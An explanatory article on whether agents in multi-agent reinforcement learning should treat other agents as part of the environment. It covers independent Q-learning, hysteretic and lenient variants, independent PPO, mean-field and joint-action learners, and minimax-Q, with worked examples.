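# Treating other agents as part of the environment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

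## What it means to treat other agents as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Everything outside the agent is its environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with several agents in one world, such as robots in a warehouse or trading programs in a market. The simplest way to design one of these agents is to give it no representation of the others. Such an agent, called an independent learner, learns from its own observations, actions and rewards as if it were alone, and treats the other agents' behavior as part of its environment.

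Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about when treating other agents as part of the environment works. Most of the terms they use come from single-agent theory.

### One agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, given a state or a history. The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

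The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates the model with a Mars rover that must bring its samples back to base. A steep slope leads straight there, but the rover falls on half of all attempts. The reward is +10 for arriving and −10 for falling, so the slope is worth 0 on average. A longer route has small negative rewards and a smaller risk of getting stuck, but with γ = 0.95 it is worth 4.1, so the rover should take it. The rover does not know any of these numbers in advance and has to learn from experience. This is feasible because the slope's 50% chance of a fall stays the same over time, whatever the rover has done before.

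Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is the best-known way to do this learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action, of the return it can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. After every step it revises one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the estimate from the latest step minus the table's previous entry, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference added to the entry. If the entry is 0.5, α is 0.1, and the step ends the task with a reward of 1, the new entry is 0.55. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries a random one. In a finite MDP, the table converges to the true values if the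 agent keeps trying every action in every state, α shrinks at a suitable rate, and the transition and reward probabilities stay fixed.

### Several agents

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, extends the MDP to several agents. Formally it is a tuple (I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, μ):

- I is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n, and S is the set of states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i.
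- T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the list of what all of them do at that step.
- Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward to agent i.
- μ is the probability distribution over starting states.

A stochastic game with a single agent is a Markov decision process (MDP). If it has several agents but only one state, it is a repeated matrix game, in which the agents face the same payoff table every round. The agents in a stochastic game may all receive the same reward, or one agent's gain may be another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

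A stochastic game also has the Markov property, but only given the joint action. An independent learner uses only its own part of that action, so the transition probabilities it faces depend on how the other agents choose theirs.

### Averaging the others away

Suppose agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others' policies produce that combination. (If they choose independently of one another, this is the product of their separate probabilities.) The next state depends on a₋ᵢ, which agent i leaves out of its reckoning. Each combination still turns up with a definite frequency, so the chance of reaching s′ is a weighted sum over all of them:

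Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), s′)

Rewards average in the same way:

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Rᵢ(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

The states S, the actions Aᵢ, and the functions Tᵢ and R̄ᵢ make up the local decision process, the one-agent problem that an independent learner faces. It has the form of an MDP. The other agents appear in it only through their policies, which are built into Tᵢ and R̄ᵢ.

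A small game illustrates the effect of treating another agent as part of the environment. Two agents meet in a corridor, and each steps to its left or its right. Each gets a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. One of them, the partner, steps left with probability 0.8.

| Partner's chance of going left | Average reward for left | Average reward for right | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
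| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | left |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | right |

To the learner, the partner's choices look like chance. The learner's actions and rewards are just like those from a gambling machine with two levers, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. If the partner starts making its usual choice with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, the learner's other action becomes the better one, even though the corridor and the payoffs have not changed.

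A Q-learner can be slow to adapt to such a change. Suppose its estimates are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right when the habit shifts. It keeps choosing left, and that estimate falls towards 0.3, which is still above its outdated estimate of 0.2 for right. It needs some exploratory steps, or an unlucky run on the left, before it tries right, where the average reward is now 0.7. The shrinking learning rate in the convergence guarantee slows adaptation further. A learner that averages all its past rewards satisfies the guarantee's condition on α, but after 1,000 rounds of going left at an average reward of 0.8 and another 1,000 at 0.3, it still values left at 0.55.

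An agent that solves its local decision process has found a best response, which is a policy that earns it the most against the given policies of the other agents. For example, going left is the best response to a partner who goes left 80% of the time. When every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the set of policies is a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The corridor game has three Nash equilibria, in which both agents go left, both go right, or both toss a coin, which earns each of them only 0.5 on average. So even if independent learners all solve their local problems and their policies stop changing, they may have reached a poor equilibrium.

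### Three kinds of partner

Whether the local decision process really is an MDP, and not just something with the same notation, depends on the others' policies.

When the other agents follow **fixed policies that depend only on the state**, the reduction is exact, but only for those particular agents. Tᵢ and R̄ᵢ do not vary with time or with anything outside the current state, so the guarantee for Q-learning still holds. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman trained a Q-learner for a million steps on a simple grid version of soccer against an opponent that moved at random. The finished policy won 99.4% of its games against that opponent and 26.1% against a hand-written one. Littman attributed the second figure partly to luck, since a slightly different hand-written opponent could have reversed the result. Luck could affect the result only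 because the training problem included no opponent except the random one.

**Fixed policies with memory.** The usual example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. With the learner's payoff first, let the payoffs be:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Learner defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

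In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would get more from mutual cooperation. The iterated prisoner's dilemma repeats this round many times, so policies can react to earlier rounds. The most famous such policy, tit-for-tat, follows a fixed rule and does not learn. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last.

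An independent learner that plays against tit-for-tat with no record of earlier rounds sees every round as the same state. Cooperating earns a reward of 3 if the learner cooperated last time and 0 if it defected. The process is history-dependent because the same action in the same state has different consequences depending on an event that the state does not record. If the learner explores at random, it will find that cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. It will settle on defection and earn 1 a round from then on.

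Adding the learner's own last action to the state fixes this. With two states, "I cooperated" and "I defected", the problem is an MDP again, and the learner can estimate how much defection reduces its later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a partner about to cooperate, constant cooperation is worth 30, constant defection 14, and alternating between the two about 26. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is the best response whenever γ is above two thirds. The one extra bit in the state reverses the learned behaviour, even though the partner and the algorithm are the same as before.

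Including the partner's memory in the state requires many more states when that memory is long. If each player has two possible moves and the partner reacts to both players' moves over the last five rounds, the learner may need 4⁵ = 1,024 states instead of one. If the learner cannot observe the events that the partner remembers, it has to estimate them from its own history.

When the partner is also learning, its policy updates change the weights π₋ᵢ in the averaging formula, and therefore Tᵢ. The process is then non-stationary, meaning that its transition or reward probabilities change over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a moving learning target. Because the partner's updates depend on the learner's past behavior, the process is also history-dependent. An independent learner has no access to the partner's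 Q-table, so it cannot treat the entire table as a very large memory and add it to the state.

Independent learning can still work, though it is no longer guaranteed to. In the corridor, two learners who both happen to favor left will each be rewarded for going left and will come to favor it more. Opinions differ on how much the loss of the guarantee matters. The review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) calls the classical framework "inappropriate for multi-agent learning" because it assumes a stationary environment, and then presents independent learning rules that provably converge in zero-sum stochastic games.

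### Where the choice came from

Stochastic games, the general multi-player model, predate Markov decision processes (MDPs), the single-agent special case. Shapley defined them in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and MDPs followed in 1957. Solan and Vieille's retrospective, also titled *Stochastic games* (2015), describes Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman had introduced Markov games to machine learning as a generalization of MDPs, but in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019) he corrected himself, describing MDPs as a restriction of stochastic games.

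Reinforcement learning nevertheless developed around the restricted model, and its first multi-agent experiments started from it. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) had Q-learning hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid. He thought the method extended "straightforwardly" to several agents if they were independent, and he used independent hunters as the benchmark for hunters that shared information. Sharing episodes or learned policies sped up learning but required communication. On tasks that took two hunters, those that could sense their partners or pass on what they saw eventually did better than independent hunters, although they could be slower at the start.

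A year later, Littman objected to the framework itself. He called the MDP view "solipsistic" because it can represent other agents only as part of the environment, and therefore only with fixed behaviour. He proposed replacing it with the Markov game.

The terms now in common use come from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). It contrasts independent learners, which ignore the other agents, with joint-action learners, which observe what the others do and estimate the value of each joint action. In the corridor game, an independent learner keeps two Q-values. A joint-action learner keeps four, and it also counts how often its partner has gone each way so that it can use the four values to choose between its own two actions. Claus and Boutilier considered ignoring the others appropriate for an agent that is unaware of them,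 cannot identify their actions, or has no reason to think that they act strategically. They warned that Q-values need not converge when several agents learn at once, but thought that ignoring the others could succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles.

Researchers have taken four approaches to other agents. Some treat them as part of the environment and accept that the environment changes as those agents learn. Others follow Littman and include every agent's action in the model. A compromise, centralized training with decentralized execution, uses information from all the agents during training to produce policies that each act on local observations alone. Finally, some researchers model the other agents as learners, so that an agent can account for how its current behaviour will change what they do later.

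## The case for leaving the other agents in the environment

The practical case for independent learning starts with what an agent can observe. A robot in a team has its own sensors and some signal of how well the team is doing. It rarely has a record of what every other robot just did, and recognizing another robot's action from sensor data is hard. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) therefore concentrates on independent learners, which don't need the other agents' actions, rewards or policies, a communication channel, or a central trainer.

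Independent learning is also cheap. Take seven agents with six actions each, an example from the same survey. Independent learners store 7 × 6 = 42 Q-values per state between them, while a table over joint actions has 6⁷ = 279,936. An eighth agent would add six values to the independent learners' total but would multiply the joint table by six. (The saving applies only to actions. If the state lists every agent's position, the number of states still grows with the team.)

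The local decision process has the form of a single-agent problem, so designers can use any single-agent algorithm. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, ran standard algorithms with default settings in four multi-agent games. They list lower computing needs and easier scaling among the approach's advantages.

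The main objection is that Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when the other agents are learning too. Supporters of independent learning mostly accept this and have looked for ways to help the learner cope better without changing its inputs.

### Independent Q-learning

In independent Q-learning, each agent i keeps its own table Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) and uses it to choose actions. After every step, it applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the entry for its own action, taking the maximum over its own actions only. The other agents' actions affect the reward and the next state, but the table doesn't include them.

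An agent that cannot observe the whole state s can use the history of its own observations and actions instead. When there are too many histories for a table, a neural network replaces the table. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual network, the deep recurrent Q-network, whose recurrent layers compress the history into an internal state and update it at every step.

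Exploration causes more trouble with several agents than with one. If each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, at least one of them does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With seven agents and ε = 0.1, that happens on 52% of steps. A learner cannot tell a partner's random trial from its settled behavior. One remedy is to lower ε over time, which makes the agents more predictable to one another. Matignon and colleagues advise this for independent Q-learning, but they found that changing a single setting of the schedule could make a successful experiment fail.

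### Hysteretic and lenient learning

When agents share a reward, exploration can make the best joint action look like the worst. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, two players each choose a, b or c and both receive the same payoff. The last two columns below give one player's estimate for each action while its partner still chooses at random.

| Player's action | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Estimate, one learning rate | Estimate, two learning rates |
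| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 | 6.67 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 | 4.76 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | 4.17 |

Ordinary Q-learning averages each row and so prefers c, although both players would earn the most if both chose a. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses two learning rates. Write δ for the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, the difference between the new estimate and the old entry. Then:

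- if δ ≥ 0, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αδ
- if δ < 0, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + βδ, where β is smaller than α

A result below the current estimate therefore moves the entry less than a result equally far above it. The last column of the table uses β = α/10. For action a, the estimate Q settles around the point where the upward updates from 11 balance the reduced downward updates from −30 and 0. That gives 11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q + 30) + Q], so Q = 6.67, and a now has the highest estimate.

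In 500 trials of the climbing game, ordinary independent Q-learning ended on the best joint action 16% of the time, and hysteretic Q-learning did so 100% of the time. Matignon and colleagues were testing their own method, hysteretic Q-learning, and tuned all the algorithms by trial and error, so the gap may be smaller on other tasks.

Hysteretic Q-learning depends on bad outcomes being caused by the partner's actions. In a variant of the game, the payoff when both players choose b is random, with an average of 7. Hysteretic Q-learning then succeeded in 82% of trials, while the success rate of distributed Q-learning, a fully optimistic method that never lowers an estimate, fell from 100% to 7%. When all the payoffs were random, hysteretic Q-learning never found the best joint action. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also notes that misleading random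 rewards still draw hysteretic learners towards poor policies.

Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. Every action has a temperature T, which falls each time the agent takes that action. In a common form, the agent skips a downward update with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. It skips about 95% of these updates when KT = 3 and about 10% when KT = 0.1. Early in training, low rewards mostly reflect partners who are still exploring. Later they are better evidence of the action's value, and by then the agent has become an ordinary averaging learner.

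*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces leniency to cooperative co-evolutionary algorithms and applies it to deep Q-networks. Matignon and colleagues thought the original version was too hard to tune, because the designer has to set separate schedules for leniency and exploration. Hysteretic learning has remained in use. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls it a foundational method and describes a later method that combines it with deep recurrent networks.

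Both repairs are meant for agents that share a reward. An opponent has good reason to repeat an action that hurts the learner, and a learner that gives little weight to its losses will keep making the choices that lead to them.

### Tagging old experience

Deep Q-learning usually stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. This stabilizes the network and gets more use out of each step. With several learners, though, the memory includes steps recorded when the partners behaved differently. The network can then learn a value that mixes a partner's old and new habits, as the corridor learner did when it averaged all its past rewards.

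Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed tagging each stored step with its stage of training. They reasoned that an agent's Q-function would stop shifting if its input included the other agents' policies. Those policies are neural networks, far too large to use as an input. But the memory only contains steps from the policies that the partners actually passed through, one after another, so the learner only needs to know how far along that path a step comes from. Foerster and colleagues added two numbers to the observation O(s):

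O′(s) = {O(s), ε, e}

Here e is the training iteration and ε is the exploration rate at that iteration. In the corridor, the network could learn a value of 0.8 for early rounds and 0.3 for late ones, and the agent could use the late value when it acts.

They tested the tag in StarCraft, a strategy game, using teams of three and five marines with a separate learner for each marine. The tag greatly improved networks that had no memory. Recurrent networks gained less, and nothing with three marines, because they could already infer the stage of training from the units' movements. For example, seemingly random moves suggested that an episode came from early in training.

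Foerster and colleagues also tried weighting each stored step by the probability of the partners' actions under their current policies, divided by the probability under their policies at the time. This helped only slightly, and it requires access to the partners' policies, which an independent learner is supposed to do without. The tag requires less, but it assumes that the partners are training on the same timetable.

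### Independent PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a single-agent algorithm that adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, gave each agent in a team its own PPO objective. Independent PPO matched or beat several methods that use shared information in training on some StarCraft maps, which revived interest in independent learning. It repeats the following cycle:

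1. Each agent follows its current policy for 64 or 128 steps and records its observations z, its actions u and the team's rewards r.
2. A critic V(z) estimates future reward from the agent's own observation. Its error at step t is δₜ = rₜ + γV(zₜ₊₁) − V(zₜ), which is positive if the step went better than the critic predicted. A weighted sum of this error and later ones gives the action's advantage, Aₜ = Σ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.
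3. The agent makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the agent maximizes the average of min[ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A ]. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is 0.2.
4. The critic trains on the same steps, and the agents then collect new ones.

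Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 before a PPO update. The agent gains nothing from raising that probability above 0.6 if the action's advantage is positive, or from lowering it below 0.4 if the advantage is negative. PPO also uses new data in every cycle, so it avoids learning from a memory full of experience with outdated versions of its partners.

In this version all the agents share one policy network and one critic network, which are trained on every agent's experience. The agents can still behave differently because their observations differ. *Parameter Sharing is Surprisingly Useful for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Hari and colleagues, 2020) explains how to extend sharing to agents with different roles or bodies. The designer adds an indicator of which agent is acting to the observation, and pads shorter observations and action lists to a common length.

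Sharing weights weakens the claim that independent learning needs no central trainer. Terry and colleagues class full sharing as the most centralized way to train, since any change to one agent's policy immediately changes everyone's. The learning remains independent in its inputs, because each agent's policy and critic use only that agent's observations.

**Why clipping might help.** The partners' policies supply the weights in the averaging formula for Tᵢ, so small policy changes in each update change Tᵢ only slightly. Clipping removes the incentive for a corridor partner who goes left with probability 0.8 to drop below 0.64 in one update. The learner's average reward for going left then falls in stages, which gives it time to adjust. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO performed poorly on all six maps they tested when they removed clipping, and that a lower learning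 rate did not make up for the loss. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because PPO also uses clipping to stabilize single-agent training.

In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) split the change in an agent's local transition probabilities into one part for each agent's update, and proved a lower bound on how much the agent's performance improves. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the total policy change across the team. If that total has a fixed limit, each of N agents can use 1/N of the limit, so the clipping range c should shrink as the team grows. In their StarCraft tests, c = 0.1 did better than 0.5 or 1.0. They recommended values such as 0.03 to 0.08 for teams of 10 or 27, but found that 0.01 made learning too slow in smaller teams.

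The result holds only if every agent's policy changes slowly. An agent that clips its own updates has no protection against a partner that doesn't. The theory therefore suits a team trained by one designer but is a poor fit for agents from different owners.

### Weakly coupled agents

Some agents affect one another through only a few channels. For example, a waiter needs to know when the food will be ready but not how the cook prepares it. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) worked out exactly what an agent must know about the rest of such a system. Their method, influence-based abstraction, builds a small local model in three steps.

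First, the designer picks out the local variables x, which must include everything that directly affects the agent's observations and rewards. Next come the influence sources u, the outside variables and actions that directly affect x. Finally, the designer finds a set D of facts from the agent's local history that is enough to predict u, in the sense that the rest of that history would not improve the prediction. The influence on the agent is the probability I(u | D), and the local model's transition probabilities are:

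p(x′ | x, D, a) = Σ I(u | D) · P(x′ | x, a, u)

The sum is over the possible values of u. This is the same kind of averaging that produced Tᵢ, but the weights can now depend on past events. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that an agent that plans with the local model finds an exact best response to the other agents' policies.

One of their examples is a Mars rover trying to reach a goal while a satellite decides whether to compute a route for it. The satellite has a limited battery and may have other rovers to help, so its decisions could be complicated. All of this affects the rover only through whether and when a route arrives, so D only has to record that. The influence is the chance at each step that the satellite computes a route.

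D is larger when two robots search a house for the same object. Each robot has to predict where the other is, because the other may find the object first. The fact that neither has found it yet is evidence about where the other has been, so D includes the history of the search.

The theorem allows partners' policies to depend on their whole histories, and even to be learning algorithms such as Q-learning. But D can then grow to include most of the agent's own history, and calculating I(u | D) is a hard inference problem in general. The method also assumes that the designer already has a model of the whole system. It supports the case made here by showing that a simple local model is enough when there are few influence sources and D is short.

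### Large populations

In a large population, an agent may depend on the others collectively but hardly at all on any one of them. Suppose each of N agents independently goes left with probability 0.8. The share going left has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points if N is 10, and 1.3 points if N is 1,000. Mean-field methods, which take their name and idea from physics, use this small variation in large populations to replace the other agents with their average.

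Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to Q-learning. They assumed that the value of a joint action to agent j is the average of its values for separate interactions with each of its Nⱼ neighbors. They then replaced each neighbor's action aₖ with the neighbors' average action āⱼ:

Qⱼ(s, a) = (1/Nⱼ) Σ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, aₖ) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ)

The average action is a list of shares, such as 75% up and 25% down. The approximation works because the neighbors' deviations from their average add up to zero, which cancels the largest source of error. The remaining error is small if Q is smooth and the agents are alike. Each agent then learns as in ordinary Q-learning, with āⱼ as an additional input.

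Yang and colleagues illustrate this with agents on a grid who choose up or down and earn more when more of their four neighbors make the same choice. The neighbors can act in 16 combinations, but the average of their actions has only five possible values. With 100 neighbors, the average would have 101 possible values, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of actions. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as a two-agent problem in which the second agent is an abstract agent representing the neighborhood.

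This is not strictly independent learning, because the agent has to observe its neighbors' actions to calculate their average. But if the population is large and its behavior is stable, the average barely varies, and an independent learner loses little by ignoring it.

Mean-field methods are less reliable when agents' behavior is correlated. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) assumes that, given the population's average strategy, an agent's neighbors choose independently of one another. Traders who all react to the same news would violate that assumption. Averaging also doesn't remove a trend that all agents share, so if all 1,000 agents are learning to go right, the average shifts with them. Yang and colleagues proved convergence under what they call a strong condition on the equilibria encountered during training,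 though their experiments converged without it.

### Inferring the partner from memory

A newer argument is that an agent can leave its partners in the environment without assuming that they are fixed. It can treat a partner's policy as a hidden part of the state and estimate it from what has happened so far in the episode. Suppose a corridor partner is equally likely to be a type that goes left 80% of the time or a type that goes left 30% of the time. After three lefts in a row, the chance that it is the first type is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³), or 95%. The learner does not need to see the partner move, because it can infer which way the partner went from its own action and reward.

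Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that agents can learn to make such inferences through ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents played the iterated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds per episode, with policies that took the entire history of the episode as input. Each agent played half of its training episodes against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed policies, each defined by a probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. One of the two training algorithms was a standard algorithm in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment.

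To examine the mechanism, Weis and colleagues trained agents with their other algorithm, which also learns to predict the course of the game, against the random fixed policies alone. These agents identified a partner's strategy and moved to a best response within a single episode, while their network weights stayed the same. (When learners from the mixed training met each other, they came to cooperate, for reasons that depend on how each one's adaptation affects the other.)

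This answers part of Littman's complaint that the single-agent view allows only for partners with fixed behavior. The complaint holds for policies that depend only on the current state, such as the memoryless learner's policy of defecting against tit-for-tat. A policy with memory can handle partners that vary between episodes and react to its actions.

Lee and colleagues compared deep Q-networks with and without memory and found that memory helped only in some tasks. In a navigation task where each agent knew only the other's target, memory let independent learners perform as well as methods with centralized training. In the arcade game Space Invaders, where the agents had little need to coordinate, the version without memory did better.

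The agent also has to train with a suitable range of partners. When Weis and colleagues removed the random fixed policies, their agents ended up defecting against each other. The researchers attribute this to the agents having no incentive to learn to tell partners apart. If the partners' own training later leads them to strategies outside that range, the agent's inferences may be wrong until it has trained against the new strategies.

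## The case for giving every agent's action a place in the model

An independent learner's problem changes when its partners change their behavior, because the learner records only its own actions. If it also recorded theirs, part of the problem would stay the same. In the corridor game, a joint-action learner has four values, one for each pair of moves, and they stay correct when the partner's chance of going left drops from 0.8 to 0.3. The transition function of any stochastic game also stays the same when partners change their behavior, because it gives fixed probabilities for each state and joint action.

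Game theory also supports modeling every agent's actions, because one agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. Until those are fixed, the agent has no single optimal policy to learn. Researchers who take this view assign values to joint actions and usually aim for an equilibrium instead of an optimum.

Seeing past actions does not reveal the next one, though. The corridor learner still has to pick a side before it knows where its partner will step. In a game with several states, this uncertainty also affects the value of a joint action, which includes later rewards that depend on how everyone will behave. Joint-action learners predict the other agents' actions from counts of their past moves, minimax-Q assumes the opponent will do whatever is worst for the learner, and Nash-Q assumes that all the agents will play an equilibrium.

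### Joint-action learners

The joint-action learner of Claus and Boutilier borrows its forecasts from fictitious play, a method that game theorists have used since 1951. It assumes that the partner will choose each action as often as it has in the past. If f(a₋ᵢ) is the observed frequency of the partner's action a₋ᵢ, the expected value of the learner's own action is

EV(aᵢ) = Σ f(a₋ᵢ) · Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

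Suppose the corridor partner goes left 80% of the time for 1,000 rounds and then 30% of the time. The joint-action learner keeps going left for another 1,500 rounds, until the overall frequency of left has fallen to 50%. It adapts slowly, but it knows what right would have earned in every round, whereas an independent learner might never switch without exploring. Claus and Boutilier considered the weight given to old evidence the method's main drawback, and got better results in early trials when they based the forecast only on recent rounds.

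The extra information made little difference in the main comparison. Two agents received a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials of 50 rounds, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat better than independent learners. Before choosing, a joint-action learner reduces its table to one expected value per action, which is roughly what an independent learner estimates directly.

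The full table is more useful in a game with penalties, where both players receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player plays a | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Player plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Player plays c | −10 | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner who is still choosing at random, a and c earn 0 on average and b earns 0.67. Both kinds of learner can therefore settle on b, for a payoff of 2. But joint-action learners have two entries of 10 in their tables, which show that a higher payoff is possible. Claus and Boutilier had them score each action by multiplying its best possible payoff by the estimated chance that the partner would make the matching choice. If an agent estimates that its partner will choose a 50% of the time, b 30% and c 20%, the scores are 5, 0.6 and 2. Agents that explored according to these scores reached a payoff of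 10 every time. When they used the best payoff alone, a and c both scored 10, and the agents could not coordinate on one of them.

### Minimax-Q

Past frequencies are a risky guide to an opponent, who can exploit a predictable forecaster. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Littman proposed minimax-Q, which values a state by what the agent can guarantee itself:

V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o) ]

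Here o is the opponent's action and π is a mixed policy, which gives a probability to each of the agent's own actions a. The agent looks for the probabilities that earn it the most against the most damaging reply. After each step it updates one entry,

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γ V(s′) ]

and then recalculates π and V(s) by linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints.

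Take an attacker who runs left or right while a defender guards one side. The attacker's current Q-values are:

| | Defender guards left | Defender guards right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker runs left | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker runs right | 1 | 0 |

The attacker's best policy is to toss a coin, and the state is worth 0.5. Now suppose the attacker runs right while the defender guards left, but gets no reward and ends up in a state worth 0. With α = 0.5, the entry for that pair of actions falls from 1 to 0.5. If the attacker runs left with probability p, it expects 0.5(1 − p) against a defender on the left and p against a defender on the right. The smaller of these two values is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, so V(s) falls to 1/3.

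The attacker should now run right more often, two thirds of the time, even though running right has become less rewarding. If it still chose each side half the time, a defender who always guarded left would hold its average reward to 0.25. Ordinary Q-learning cannot find this randomized policy because it learns a single best action for each state, and here the defender can block any fixed choice.

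Littman's soccer experiment tested whether including the opponent's action in the model matters in play. Two players moved on a 4-by-5 grid, each choosing one of four directions or standing still. They chose at the same time, and the program carried out the two moves in random order. A player with the ball lost it by trying to enter the other's square, so standing in the way was a good defense. A goal was worth one point, and the discount factor γ was 0.9.

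Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, one for each combination of algorithm (minimax-Q or ordinary Q-learning) and training opponent (a random player or a second learner of the same design). He then froze the policies and tested each against the random player, a hand-written player, and a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained to beat it.

| Policy | Wins against random | Wins against hand-written | Wins against its challenger |
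| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-Q, trained on random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained on minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained on random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained on Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Independent learning was excellent at finding weaknesses in a fixed policy but bad at producing a policy that had none. The policy with the best record against the hand-written player never beat its challenger. Both Q-learned policies were deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defense. The minimax-Q policies should in theory have broken even against their challengers, and Littman attributed their shortfall to incomplete training. The challengers were also independent learners, but each faced a frozen opponent, which is exactly the case in which treating the opponent as part of the environment is sound.

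Minimax-Q's safety is a disadvantage when the opponent is weak. In 100,000 steps against the random player, the Q-learner trained against that player finished 11,300 games, while the minimax-Q learner with the same training finished 6,500.

Critics also questioned the frozen policies, arguing that an agent that kept learning could adjust whenever an opponent began to exploit it, and might not need a mixed policy at all. In 2019, Littman granted that separating training from testing was awkward, but thought it reasonable to want a good finished policy. His original paper had also pointed out that an opponent could lead a constantly adapting agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. He did concede that an uncooperative opponent in training can keep minimax-Q away from parts of the game that it will need later.

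### Taking turns

The soccer players need to randomize because they choose simultaneously. If the opponent moves second and sees the agent's move, the value equation loses its probabilities:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over o of Q(s, a, o) ]

In games of this kind, such as chess and backgammon, some deterministic policy is always as good as the best mixed one, so no linear program is needed.

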